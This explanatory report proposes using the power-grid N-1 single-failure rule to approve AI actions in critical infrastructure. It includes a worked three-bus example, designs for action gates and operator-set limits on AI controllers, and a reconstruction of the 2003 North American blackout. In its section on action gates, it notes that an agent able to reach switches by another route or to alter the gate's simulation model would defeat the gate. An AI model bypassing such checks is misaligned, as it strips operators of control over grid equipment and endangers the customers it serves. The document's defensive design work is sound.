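# Approving AI actions in critical infrastructure by the single-failure rule of power grids

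## The single-failure rule and the proposal to apply it to AI

Operators of electric power grids follow a rule called N-1. N stands for all the elements in service, such as lines, transformers and generators, and N-1 for the same system with one element lost. Operators must keep the grid in a state where it could lose any single element on an agreed list and still stay within its limits. Engineers have built AI systems that propose actions on a grid and, in simulation, carry them out. This report examines whether the same rule could settle which actions an AI may take, on a grid or in other critical infrastructure. The idea is an analogy, not an existing regulation for AI, and whether it holds depends on how grids fail and how operators check them.

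### How one failure spreads

Grid operators can turn generators up or down and switch lines in or out, but they generally cannot send power down a chosen line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that alternating current divides among all the connected paths from generators to customers, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its total opposition to the current). A line with half the impedance of its neighbour carries twice the power, whatever its capacity. When a line drops out, its share moves at once to the remaining paths, again according to their impedance.

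Suppose two identical lines feed a town that draws 200 megawatts, and each line can safely carry 150. Each normally carries 100, which is within its limit. If lightning takes out one line, the other carries all 200, a third more than its limit.

An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, current jumps the gap. A relay, which measures the line's current and voltage, detects the fault and trips the line, opening circuit breakers to disconnect it. The power it was carrying shifts to neighbouring lines. Relays there may measure such high current and low voltage that they cannot distinguish the overload from a short circuit, and they trip healthy lines. Generators also trip to protect themselves from the electrical swings. This is a cascade, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force judged that no human intervention can stop one once it has started.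 The fast part of the 2003 cascade took about three minutes.

When a generator is lost, generation falls short of demand, and the frequency of the whole interconnected system drops below its normal value, 60 cycles a second in North America. If it drops far enough, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest, a step called load shedding.

Several bodies share the work of preventing this. In the United States, a balancing authority matches supply and demand within its area and, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, may direct utilities to shed load when supply runs short. A reliability coordinator has authority over reliability in a wider region and coordinates the response to emergencies there. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, sets the standards under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission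 (FERC). FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) traces that role to section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added after the 2003 blackout. In the European Union, transmission system operators have the main responsibility, and each runs the high-voltage network of a country or part of one.

### What operators check

A contingency is the sudden loss or failure of an element of the system. NERC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2007) includes lines, generators, circuit breakers, and switches among the elements. The contingency list is the set of failures that an operator simulates. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a system meets N-1 if the elements still running after a contingency can adapt to the new situation without exceeding their operating limits. Those limits cover equipment heating, voltage, and stability, which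 includes the ability of all generators to keep turning in step.

To run the check, a program called a state estimator infers the grid's present state from incomplete, noisy measurements. Other software then deletes one listed element from a model of that state, recalculates the flows and voltages, and compares them with the limits. It puts the element back and repeats the process with the next one.

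A weaker test, the base-case check, covers only the system with nothing failed. The town with two lines passes it, since 100 is less than 150, but fails N-1. A European Commission regulation calls this condition the "alert state", in which at least one listed contingency would break the limits even after the operator had used every available remedy. Everything on the operator's screen may still look normal. An AI that had learned only to keep all present flows within limits could steer a grid into the alert state and hold it there.

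A grid can pass N-1 even if it needs corrective action after a failure, but the pass then depends on operators or automatic systems acting in time. Corrective actions bring the system back within limits before equipment is damaged or trips. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) lists the usual ones, including rescheduling generators, calling on reserves and reconnecting the network in a different pattern. They work because most equipment can bear a moderate overload for a while. If the town's surviving line can carry 200 megawatts for fifteen minutes, and a local generator can supply 50 megawatts within ten, the town may pass after all. Sometimes the action comes from a remedial action scheme, which automatically detects set conditions and responds, for instance by tripping generators or shedding load.

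After a failure, the operator must secure the grid again, because the damaged grid has its own worst contingency. Under the NERC policy in force in 2003, operators had at most 30 minutes to make the system able to withstand the next contingency.

The rule is deterministic. A state fails if any failure on the list, however unlikely, is predicted to cause a violation. A line that trips twice a year is treated the same as a transformer that has run for thirty years without a fault. The operator may consider likelihood when drawing up the list, but not when applying the rule. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, call this "minimax reasoning embedded in institutions", meaning planning for adverse conditions rather than typical days.

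Much of the rule's appeal for AI is that it does not use probabilities. A rule that weighed them would need a trustworthy figure for how often a given AI system will issue a harmful command, and nobody has one, least of all for conditions the system has never met. Under N-1, the operator needs to know only whether the grid would survive the command. Ignoring probabilities also makes the rule somewhat crude. It can block a useful action because of a failure that will almost never happen, and it can approve an action that leaves the grid exposed to a fairly likely pair of failures.

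### Three assumptions

A pass is worth having only if the contingency list is complete, the model is correct and the failures are independent of one another.

No list of contingencies is strictly complete, but European law defines which ones count as ordinary. The European Commission's regulation calls the loss of a single branch or injection (roughly, one line or one generator) an ordinary contingency. Several losses at once from a common cause are an exceptional contingency. Several at once without a common cause are "out of range", as is a loss of generation larger than the sudden imbalance for which operators size their reserves. *Operational Security*, the part of the regulation on day-to-day running, also requires transmission operators to look for ways to reduce the effects of exceptional contingencies. A separate European regulation on preparing for electricity crises, reproduced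 by EU Monitor, calls for scenarios that include accidents beyond N-1. An engineer listing possible failures of lines and generators can start from a map, but it is much less clear how to list the ways an AI could go wrong. It might stop responding, send one wrong setting, or send a hundred commands that are reasonable individually but cause severe damage in the order sent.

The model can be wrong about something as simple as a line's limit. After the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy, the utility that owned the critical Sammis-Star line in Ohio, had been operating it with an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical loading. A neighbouring utility and two reliability coordinators had the limit at 1,076. A predicted flow of 1,200 would therefore have passed FirstEnergy's check and failed the other three. The usual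 calculation also leaves out the seconds between a failure and the point where the flows settle. *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025) warns that these static methods often miss short, severe overloads that could set off further trouble, especially in large systems with much renewable generation.

Preparing for one failure at a time is tolerable on the assumption that failures are independent. If a line fails once a year on average, and its failures are unrelated to its neighbour's, the chance that it fails in the half hour after the neighbour is lost is about 1 in 17,500, which an operator can accept. That figure does not apply if the two lines hang from the same towers in a thunderstorm. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force held that several contingencies in one area are more likely to be connected than random, and it noted that operators in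 a few places prepare for two simultaneous losses, N-2, where lines share a structure.

Operators could in principle plan for pairs of failures everywhere on the grid. A list of 1,000 single failures gives 499,500 pairs to calculate, but responding to them is the larger problem. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* points out that rerouting power or rescheduling generators may no longer be enough after two losses, particularly if both hit major corridors. A grid would need a great deal of idle capacity to survive every pair.

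Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several elements fail together because they share a cause. The cause can be physical, such as a tower or a storm, or it can be software. Identical controllers in a thousand towns share no equipment, but if they all run the same faulty software, they may all fail in the same second.

### Testing the action and testing the controller

Applying N-1 to an AI could mean testing either the actions it proposes or the AI itself as the controller. For example, software that runs the four lifts in an office building might propose taking one out of service for cleaning on a busy Monday morning. The test of the action is whether the building could still cope if one of the other three lifts broke down during the cleaning. The test of the controller is whether it could cope if the software crashed or held all four lifts in the basement. A building with plenty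 of lifts but a locked staircase would pass the first test and fail the second, because people would have no other way to move between floors.

On a grid, the AI might propose opening a line so that a crew can repair it. To test that action, the operator simulates the grid with the line open and removes each of the other listed elements in the simulation, one at a time. The operator allows the line to be opened only if the system stays within limits in every case. The result holds only for that action in that state of the grid, so the next proposal needs a new test.

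To test an AI controller, the operator adds it to the contingency list alongside the lines and generators. The contingency is that the AI stops, or does something wrong with everything it controls. Suppose it controls 400 megawatts of batteries. If it switches them from full discharge to full charge, the grid loses 800 megawatts in moments, as it would if a large power station tripped. If the grid could not ride through that loss, the operator would have to give the AI fewer batteries or put a limit on them that the AI could not change. The operator needs an honest account of how much equipment one mistake could affect, but does not have to judge how capable or well-behaved the AI is.

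The tests overlap where corrective actions are concerned. A grid might pass N-1 only because an AI will reschedule generators within ten minutes of a failure. Every action may then pass its test even though the grid depends on the AI working when that failure occurs. The AI's failure to act therefore belongs on the list of failures to test, combined with the failure it was supposed to correct. Testing that combination already takes the operator beyond single failures.

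Dai and colleagues, who work in operations research, have published the nearest statement of the proposal. They argue that grid operators should filter an AI's recommendations through security constraints and have an explicit fallback, ranging from cautious rescheduling of generators to controlled load shedding. The filter is close to testing the action, and the fallback goes some way towards testing the controller, though they do not put the controller on the contingency list. Their article, which they describe as conceptual, includes no trial on a grid. Approving a machine in advance does have a precedent, since remedial action schemes already go through a formal review.

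### The kinds of AI in question

Some AI tools only forecast demand, flag odd measurements or recommend a switching plan, and a person decides what to do. An operator can still test the action by simulating it, as with a recommendation from any other source. The controller in this case is the person together with the tool, and it would operate wrongly if the person followed bad advice.

A learned controller acts directly, and its behaviour comes from training on data or simulation, not from rules written by engineers. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes one, with a safety layer that can override it, and tests it on a simulated grid of 140 nodes against 20 generator losses and 20 line losses. The simulation reached a solution in all 20 generator cases, and the frequency held at 60 cycles a second, with the safety layer intervening about 1% of the time. Only one of the 20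 line cases reached a solution. The researchers attributed the other 19 results to the solver and a model grid that is notoriously hard to solve, and they may well be right. But an unsolved case does not show that the grid would survive, so an operator applying N-1 strictly would have to count those 19 as not passed. The solved cases also give little reason to prefer the learned controller, because a conventional one held the frequency equally well in them.

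An AI agent here means a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, usually with a language model at its centre. Jin, Kim and Kwon built such agents in *GridMind* (2025). One of them has tools for solving the base case, running a full N-1 analysis and examining a particular outage, and it is instructed to solve the base case first. The language model picks the tool and explains the result, while conventional software does the calculation. This agent studies the grid and recommends reinforcements, but none of its listed tools operates a switch. How much authority to give an agent is a separate decision from how to build it, and Dai and colleagues distinguish decision support, automation with a human in the loop, and full autonomy.

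If the same agent had switching tools, it could run an N-1 study on its own proposal, misread the result and go ahead. The proposed remedy is an action gate, software outside the agent that simulates each proposed action and releases or blocks it. The gate has to control the only route to the equipment. If the agent can reach a switch some other way or alter the gate's simulation model, passing the gate gives little assurance of safety.

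## A worked approval on a three-bus grid

A grid small enough to solve by hand shows how an operator computes N-1 and how an AI's proposal can get past a weaker check. The grid has three buses, which are junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle, and each can carry 160 megawatts (MW) continuously. Customers at bus 3 draw 200 MW, of which a power station at bus 1 supplies 150 MW and a generator at bus 3 supplies 50 MW. Bus 2 has no generators or customers, so power only passes through it.

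Two assumptions keep the contingency list short. The station at bus 1 has several units with spare capacity, so if one trips, the others make up its output and the line flows don't change. The generator at bus 3 is a single machine already at its maximum. That leaves four contingencies to calculate: the loss of each of the three lines and the loss of that generator.

### Calculating the flows

Bus 1 sends 150 MW to bus 3. The direct route uses one line and the route through bus 2 uses two, so the longer route has twice the impedance and carries half as much power. Line 1-3 carries 100 MW, and lines 1-2 and 2-3 carry 50 MW each.

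On a grid with thousands of buses nobody can see the answer by inspection, and engineers usually start with a simplified model called DC power flow. The grid it describes still runs on alternating current. The name comes from the equations, which look like those of a direct-current circuit. The model assumes that the lines have no resistance, that every bus is at its normal voltage, and that voltage angles differ only slightly from bus to bus. (The voltage at each bus rises and falls in a wave, and the angle measures how far one bus's wave runs ahead of another's.) Ronellenfitsch, Manik and colleagues (2016), in *Dual theory of transmission line outages*, build the model from two relations. The flow on a line from bus m to bus n depends on the difference in angle, θ, and on the line's reactance, x, which is the main part of its impedance:

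flow from m to n = (θₘ − θₙ) / x

The other relation is that the flows leaving a bus must add up to the power put in there, meaning generation minus load. With units chosen so that x is 1, and bus 3 as the reference with an angle of zero, buses 1 and 2 give two equations:

(θ₁ − θ₂) + θ₁ = 150

(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ₂ = 0

The equation for bus 2 gives θ₂ = θ₁/2. Substituting this into the equation for bus 1 gives θ₁ = 100 and θ₂ = 50. Line 1-3 therefore carries 100 MW, and each of the other lines carries 50 MW.

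Instead of deleting a line and solving the equations again, a computer can use the line outage distribution factor, the fraction of the lost line's flow that moves to some other line:

new flow on line k = old flow on line k + factor × old flow on the lost line

The factor comes from the intact network. Imagine sending one extra megawatt from one end of the doomed line to the other, with every line still in service. Some of it travels over the doomed line itself and some over line k. Then:

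factor = share on line k / (1 − share on the doomed line)

For the loss of line 1-3, the extra megawatt goes from bus 1 to bus 3. Two thirds of it flows on line 1-3 and one third on line 1-2, so the factor for line 1-2 is 1/3 divided by (1 − 2/3), which is 1. All of the lost 100 MW therefore moves to line 1-2, which then carries 150 MW.

The reason for the division becomes clear if we imagine injecting an extra 300 MW at bus 1 and taking it out at bus 3. Two thirds of it, 200 MW, would flow over line 1-3 and bring that line's total to 300 MW. The line would then carry exactly the power added at one end and removed at the other, so the rest of the network would behave as if the line were gone. The remaining third, 100 MW, would flow through bus 2 and raise the flow there from 50 to 150 MW. The 300 MW comes from dividing the line's original 100 MW by one third, the share of the injected power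 that goes through bus 2.

The same arithmetic gives every entry on the list. All flows are in megawatts.

| What fails | Line 1-3 | Line 1-2 | Line 2-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Line 1-3 | out | 150 | 150 |
| Line 1-2 | 150 | out | 0 |
| Line 2-3 | 150 | 0 | out |
| Generator at bus 3 | 133 | 67 | 67 |

In the last row, bus 1 has taken over the missing 50 MW and exports 200 MW. No line carries more than 160 MW in any row, so the grid meets N-1. Whichever line fails, the surviving route carries everything bus 1 exports, so with all three lines in service, checking N-1 only requires checking that this export is at most 160 MW. It is currently 10 MW below that limit.

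### Two proposals that pass the base-case check

Suppose power from bus 1 costs $30 a megawatt-hour and power from bus 3 costs $50. An AI proposes to raise bus 1 to 170 MW and lower bus 3 to 30 MW, which would save $400 an hour. The new flows would be 113 MW on line 1-3 and 57 MW on the route through bus 2. Both are below 160 MW, so the plan passes the base-case check.

The plan fails N-1 because, if line 1-3 trips, the route through bus 2 has to carry 170 MW on lines that can carry only 160 MW. An action gate would block the plan, but it could also report that 160 MW at bus 1 and 40 MW at bus 3 would pass, which would keep half the saving.

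On this grid, the base-case check would pass any shift of generation from bus 3 to bus 1. With all lines in service, line 1-3 carries two thirds of bus 1's export, so it reaches its 160 MW limit only when bus 1 exports 240 MW, and customers draw only 200 MW. An AI held only to that check could shut down the generator at bus 3.

The other proposal is to open line 1-2 so that a crew can repair it. Line 1-3 then carries all 150 MW, which is 94% of its limit, and the base case again passes. But if line 1-3 trips during the repair, nothing connects bus 1 to the customers. The generator at bus 3 can supply only 50 MW, which leaves 150 MW of demand unserved. The plan also fails, less obviously, if the generator at bus 3 trips, because line 1-3 then has to carry 200 MW, which is over its limit.

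The outage factor can't be calculated for the loss of line 1-3 when line 1-2 is already open. An extra megawatt sent from bus 1 to bus 3 would travel entirely over line 1-3, so the factor's denominator is 1 − 1, or zero. The gate has to count a missing result as a failure until another calculation shows that the grid survives. If it were programmed to skip cases that produce no number, it would skip the worst case on the list.

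No adjustment at bus 1 can make the repair plan acceptable, because the problem is a missing route. The operator could wait until demand at bus 3 falls below 50 MW, or bring in a temporary generator. On a large grid with many parallel routes, opening one line is usually less disruptive and sometimes relieves an overload elsewhere.

### Two approvals that fail together

Suppose two AI agents manage different units at the bus 1 station. Each proposes to generate 8 MW more there and 8 MW less at bus 3. The gate simulates the first agent's proposal against the grid's present state, finds that bus 1 would export 158 MW, and approves it. A few seconds later, before any generator has changed its output, the gate simulates the second agent's proposal against the same state, gets the same result, and approves it too. When both agents go ahead, bus 1 exports 166 MW and the grid can no longer survive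 the loss of a line.

Neither agent did anything wrong, and both simulations were correct. The gate counted the same 10 MW of margin twice, once for each agent's action.

The gate could fix this by handling one proposal at a time and waiting for the grid to settle before taking the next. That is safe but slow, since a generator may take many minutes to reach its new output. Each agent could instead have a fixed allowance of 5 MW, but this wastes margin whenever one of them doesn't need it. It would be better for the gate to keep a ledger of approved actions and simulate each new proposal as if the earlier ones had already happened. The second request for 8 MW would then fail, and the agent could ask for 2 MW instead.

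A ledger can overstate the available margin if it counts an approved reduction before it happens. Suppose the gate approves one agent's request to lower bus 1 by 10 MW, to 140 MW. Because the ledger already includes that reduction, the gate then approves another agent's request to raise bus 1 by 18 MW, to 158 MW. If the reduction never happens, because a valve sticks or the first agent changes its plan, bus 1 ends up at 168 MW. The gate should therefore count actions that use up margin as soon as it approves them, and actions that free margin only once measurements confirm them.

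A ledger works only if every action that affects the same lines passes through it. If two approval gates cover the same corridor but keep separate ledgers, they can repeat the original mistake.

### A rating that lasts 15 minutes

Suppose each line in the triangle has a 15-minute rating of 180 MW as well as its continuous rating of 160 MW. The plan with 170 MW at bus 1 could now pass the single-failure rule. If line 1-3 trips, the other route carries 170 MW, which is within its 15-minute rating. Someone must then move at least 10 MW of generation from bus 1 back to bus 3 within 15 minutes.

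PJM, which runs the transmission grid across a large part of the eastern United States, follows a rule of this form (PJM 2026). Its operators keep present flows within normal ratings and ensure that flows would be within higher emergency ratings immediately after any single failure. After a real failure, they have 30 minutes to return flows to within normal ratings and protect the system against the next failure. If the actual flow on a line exceeds its emergency rating, they must usually reduce it within 15 minutes, cutting off customers if necessary. If the flow exceeds the still higher "load dump" rating, they have 5 minutes.

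Whether the 170 MW plan is acceptable therefore depends on the generator's spare capacity, how fast it can raise its output, and how quickly somebody responds, none of which the flow calculation includes. The plan runs the generator at bus 3 at 30 MW, which leaves 20 MW of spare capacity. If the generator can raise its output by 1 MW a minute, the 10 MW correction takes ten minutes, which leaves five minutes for somebody to notice the failure and act. At half that speed, the correction takes twenty minutes and exceeds the fifteen-minute limit, so the plan is unacceptable.

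Who makes the correction also matters. PJM includes a remedial action scheme's response in the contingency. It confirms that the scheme is working, then has its software simulate the loss followed by the scheme's action. In real-time operation, PJM does this only for schemes it has documented and approved. For the triangle, the entry for line 1-3 would become "line 1-3 trips, then bus 3 rises by 10 MW".

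If an AI is to make the correction, the approval should also cover the case where line 1-3 trips and the AI does nothing. The route through bus 2 would stay at 170 MW beyond the 15 minutes allowed and might sag and trip, cutting off bus 1. PJM takes no advance precautions against the equivalent case for a remedial action scheme. It treats the loss of a line and the failure of the associated scheme as a double contingency, reasoning that each scheme has redundancy built in. That is reasonable for a scheme with duplicated sensors and relays, but not for an AI agent running on one server. A second copy of the agent would protect against a broken server but not against a mistake that both copies make.

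The operator can still accept the plan if it has a fallback that works without the AI. A person or a simple relay can disconnect 10 MW of customers at bus 3, which would let bus 1 come down to 160 MW. The AI's failure would then interrupt 10 MW of demand for a while without threatening the rest.

The triangle is too small to meet the last part of PJM's rule. Once line 1-3 is out, only one route connects bus 1 to the customers, and losing either line on it would break that connection. With the equipment in the example, operators could prepare for that loss only by disconnecting most of the customers in advance.

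### Testing the controller

We test the controller from the original state, with 150 MW at bus 1 and 50 MW at bus 3, assuming that an AI controls only the generator at bus 3.

The controller's worst mistake is to cut that generator to zero. Bus 1 then makes up the difference and exports 200 MW, with 133 MW flowing over line 1-3 and 67 MW through bus 2. The grid survives, and the flows match the bottom row of the table because losing the generator has the same effect on the lines whether it breaks down or the AI turns it off. Adding the controller to the contingency list therefore adds no new constraint here, since its worst error is no worse than a failure already on the list.

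If line 1-3 is lost as well, the other route has to carry 200 MW, which is above even the 15-minute rating. N-1 taken literally does not require the grid to survive these two failures, or the loss of the generator and a line at once. An operator might reasonably ask why the AI should face a harder test than the machine it controls.

The combination of AI error and line loss belongs on the list, at least until the controller has a long record. A generator that trips sets off alarms, whereas a wrong instruction can look like an ordinary one. While the error lasts, losing one line would cause an overload that the grid cannot withstand. If operators notice the error within half an hour, the risk of losing the line in that time is tiny. But if the error goes unnoticed for a week, a line that fails about once a year has about a 1 in 50 chance of failing too. The failures may also not be independent.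 When a line trips, the flows and voltages that the AI receives change abruptly, perhaps to values that were not in its training data, and the AI is most likely to do something strange then.

The calculation then limits how far the AI may cut the generator's output. If the AI wrongly cuts it by c megawatts and line 1-3 fails, the surviving route carries 150 + c megawatts. The route's 15-minute rating is 180 MW, so c can be at most 30. A device outside the AI that blocks larger cuts would keep at least 20 MW of generation at bus 3 and at most 180 MW on the surviving route. An operator who did not want to rely on the short-term rating would have to set the cap at 10 MW.

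The cap is better stated as a floor, so that the AI may never take bus 3 below 20 MW. A limit of 30 MW per command does not stop an AI that sends two commands. A limit measured from the generator's present output is also wrong once that output changes. If the operator approves the plan with 170 MW at bus 1 and 30 MW at bus 3 but leaves the cap unchanged, the AI can again cut the generator to zero, which removes the protection. A floor covers repeated commands and holds under both plans. It changes only with demand, so if customers draw 210 MW, the floor has to rise to 30 MW.

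With the floor in place, the worst combination still leaves a line at its 15-minute rating, and someone has to raise the generator at bus 3 to 40 MW or disconnect 20 MW of customers before the 15 minutes are up. The AI that has just malfunctioned cannot be the one to do this, so the operator needs a way to take back control of the generator. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists manual control after a malfunction among the things a new tool must offer before control-room staff will accept it.

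The calculation has to cover everything the AI controls together. If the AI can also open line 1-2, a single error could open that line and cut bus 3 to its floor. Line 1-3 would then carry 180 MW, which it can do for 15 minutes. But if line 1-3 also failed, bus 1 would be cut off, whatever the floor on bus 3. An operator could therefore give the AI control of line 1-2 if the test covers only the AI's error, but not if it covers that error together with the loss of a line.

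California's grid operator already sets limits of this kind for automatic schemes. *ISO Planning Standards Update Issue Paper* (California ISO, 2026) describes ceilings on how much generation may depend on a single line or a pair of lines, and the operator has applied the same ceilings to the generation that a remedial action scheme may disconnect. It did this to avoid driving up contingency reserves, the spare capacity that operators keep ready for a sudden loss. If a scheme could disconnect more generation than any single line failure would, the operator might need extra reserve just to cover the scheme. The operator put these limits under review in July 2026 because the system has grown and standards have changed. The same reasoning applies to an AI, which should not be able to remove more generation in one mistake than the reserves can replace. In the triangle, bus 1 needs at least 30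 MW of spare output to cover the AI's permitted error, and it already needs 50 MW to cover the loss of the generator.

### What a real grid adds

The triangle's starting flows were given, but in a control room they come from the state estimator. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe its output as the base case for further analysis, so an error in it carries into every contingency studied afterward. If bus 1 is exporting 156 MW when the estimate is 150 MW, a gate will approve an extra 8 MW and the bus will end up exporting 164 MW. The gate would have to hold back a margin for that uncertainty, and a 6 MW error would use most of the 10 MW to spare.

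PJM also changes a line's limit, called its rating, with the air temperature and between day and night, and some owners calculate ratings continuously from local weather. If PJM and a line's owner disagree about a rating, operators use the lower one until the two agree. In 2003 that practice would have replaced FirstEnergy's limit for the Sammis-Star line with its neighbour's lower one. An action gate could follow the same rule with almost no extra work.

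The simple model also leaves out voltage. To calculate it, engineers solve the full AC power-flow equations, which include reactive power, the power that moves back and forth to sustain magnetic fields in lines and machines. A line uses reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its flow. Losing line 1-3 raises the sum of the squared flows in the triangle from 15,000 to 45,000, so the lines need about three times as much reactive power. If nearby equipment cannot supply it, the voltage at bus 3 falls even though no line is overloaded. On its 500-kilovolt network, PJM generally requires voltage to stay at or above 485 kilovolts after a simulated failure and to fall by no more than 5%.

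The grid in the example could pass every test of line loading and still leave its operators unable to reconnect line 1-3, because losing the line widens the angle between buses 1 and 3. Before the failure, the angle was 100 in the units used above. Afterwards the power crosses two lines in a row with 150 MW on each, and the angle is 300. A relay prevents the breaker from closing if the voltage angles on its two sides are too far apart, because the jolt could damage generators. PJM therefore checks, for each simulated failure, that the angle would stay below the relay's setting by a safe margin, which is ten degrees on the 500-kilovolt network.

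Power-flow equations describe the grid only after it has settled, so stability needs another calculation. Control rooms have separate tools for this. Cassiadoro and colleagues found little connection between a control room's systems, so staff have to look at the results one by one and draw their own conclusions. A gate that checked only the contingency software would miss anything the stability software had found.

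### How many cases there are

A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single outages, which is a manageable number to simulate. T&D World's *California ISO Adds Real-Time Contingency Analysis Software* reports that the California operator configured its system to simulate up to 10,000 contingencies every two minutes. Control rooms repeat this real-time contingency analysis all day, partly because regulators require it. An action gate would need a separate two-minute run for each proposal, so a gate that checked the full list on one such system could judge 30 proposals an hour. That is plenty for human operators but very few for a group of AI agents.

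Screening makes the work faster. *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021) describes the common practice, in which engineers first run every contingency through the DC model, using outage factors that need only the network as it was before the failure. They then run a full AC calculation on the cases that show a violation. Because the DC model leaves out voltage changes, this screening may miss a failure that lowers the voltage without overloading anything.

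The same 10,000 elements form 49,995,000 possible double outages, which would take almost a week to check at the California system's configured rate. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reports in its *Achievements* that it solved a million double outages of the western North American grid in half a minute on 10,240 processor cores. At that speed, 50 million would take about 25 minutes, by which time the grid has changed. Engineers therefore try to find the dangerous pairs without calculating them all. *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) calculates the factors for double outages from those already known for single outages and uses them to narrow the list. Operators also choose pairs by hand. PJM does not normally guard against losing two circuits that share a tower, but it may do so when it has declared conservative operations.

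An AI agent may be worse than a simple script at choosing which cases deserve a closer look. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar task on a standard 39-bus grid, whose 46 branches form 1,035 pairs. Each method had to find the 20 worst pairs but could run exact checks on only 80. A simple script that picked the pairs with the most heavily loaded branches found 52% of the worst pairs. GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models tested, averaged 30%, and its results varied widely between versions of the grid. A script that ranked pairs by approximate outage factors found 8%, no better than picking at random.

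The poor result for outage factors may be partly due to the benchmark's scoring. The benchmark measured severity with the DC model and added a penalty when a pair of outages split the grid, which is exactly when the factors divide by zero. The experiment also covered only pairs on one small network, and newer models may search better. Still, there is no need to risk an incomplete search for single outages, because the list is short enough for the gate to run in full without asking the agent which failures to consider.

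## The 2003 North American blackout and the enforcement of the rule

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight U.S. states and Ontario, some of them for four days. N-1 was then an industry policy, and the grid complied with it until an hour before the collapse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the afternoon almost minute by minute, so we can compare the grid's actual state with what people in the control rooms believed.

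The blackout began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy supplied Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw 37 control areas. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to the south and had a different coordinator, PJM.

### Two control rooms lose their tools

At about 12:15 MISO's state estimator gave a result with too large an error because its model still showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good contingency analysis by 13:07. While working on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch.

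MISO noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator still could not reach a solution because the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. The line lay in PJM's territory, and no automatic link carried its status to MISO's model. A MISO operator told the engineer, wrongly, that the line was in service, and the engineer spent about twenty minutes trying to make the model work on that basis. A call to PJM then established that the line was out. MISO had a contingency analysis again at 15:41 and fully automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. The loss of Stuart-Atlanta mattered only because it disabled MISO's model, since it made no real difference to the flows in FirstEnergy's area.

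FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14 while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running the software failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A standby AI agent that inherits the first agent's memory and unfinished tasks could fail in the same way.

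FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both servers but did not tell the operators. They restarted the first server at 15:08 and confirmed that its programs were running. No alarms were reaching the control room, but the staff did not check with the operators.

The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have found each lost line by searching through their screens, but they had no reason to search, since no alarms normally meant all was well. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the software, and no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO that it had lost such a tool.

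### When the grid stopped meeting N-1

To find out when the grid became insecure, the Task Force built a model of the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers roughly the eastern two thirds of the United States and Canada. The model had more than 43,000 buses, and investigators spent thousands of hours adjusting it until it matched measurements from over 1,500 places at 15:05. They then simulated more than 800 contingencies, and none violated a limit on line loading or voltage.

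The grid still met N-1 at 15:05, although Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland, had tripped at 13:31 and FirstEnergy had been without alarms for 51 minutes.

At 15:05:41 FirstEnergy lost Harding-Chamberlin, a 345-kilovolt line into the Cleveland area. Flows on the remaining lines stayed within their normal ratings, so the grid would still have passed a base-case check, but it no longer met N-1. In the investigators' simulations, losing the Hanna-Juniper line as well pushed another line past its emergency rating, and losing the Perry nuclear plant instead did the same to two lines. These overloads disappeared when the investigators simulated the same conditions with the Eastlake 5 generator still running.

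The policy at the time gave FirstEnergy until 15:35 to make the grid secure again. Its operators took no action because they did not know they had lost a line. FirstEnergy had a contingency analysis program, which staff ran by hand because the automatic version had caused problems since 1995. The program was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it.

MISO received the signals from the Harding-Chamberlin line's circuit breakers, but its screens did not show that the line was out. Staff learned of the loss that evening when they went through the breaker log. Another MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, still treated Harding-Chamberlin as in service and predicted no overload. The Task Force reports that MISO's contingency software showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them in FirstEnergy's area, and that nothing indicates MISO addressed them.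 Many of these may have been false, since the investigators' own model shows no violations at 15:05, and operators who see hundreds of doubtful warnings are likely to miss a real one.

Hanna-Juniper tripped at 15:32. This was one of the two losses that the grid could not safely take. Four minutes later MISO, unaware of the trip, phoned FirstEnergy to warn what would happen if Hanna-Juniper failed. Meanwhile, AEP asked PJM to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled power transfers to relieve Star-South Canton, a line it shared with FirstEnergy. AEP and PJM did not know that Hanna-Juniper had tripped either. The Task Force later calculated that the cut would have achieved little, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

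FirstEnergy received several hints of trouble by telephone. The Star-South Canton line had briefly tripped at 14:27, and AEP called about it at 14:32 and again at 15:19. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. The line tripped for good at 15:41. A minute later, an operator told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating. By 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet the operators kept looking for the cause elsewhere, and at 15:56 one of them suggested that "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

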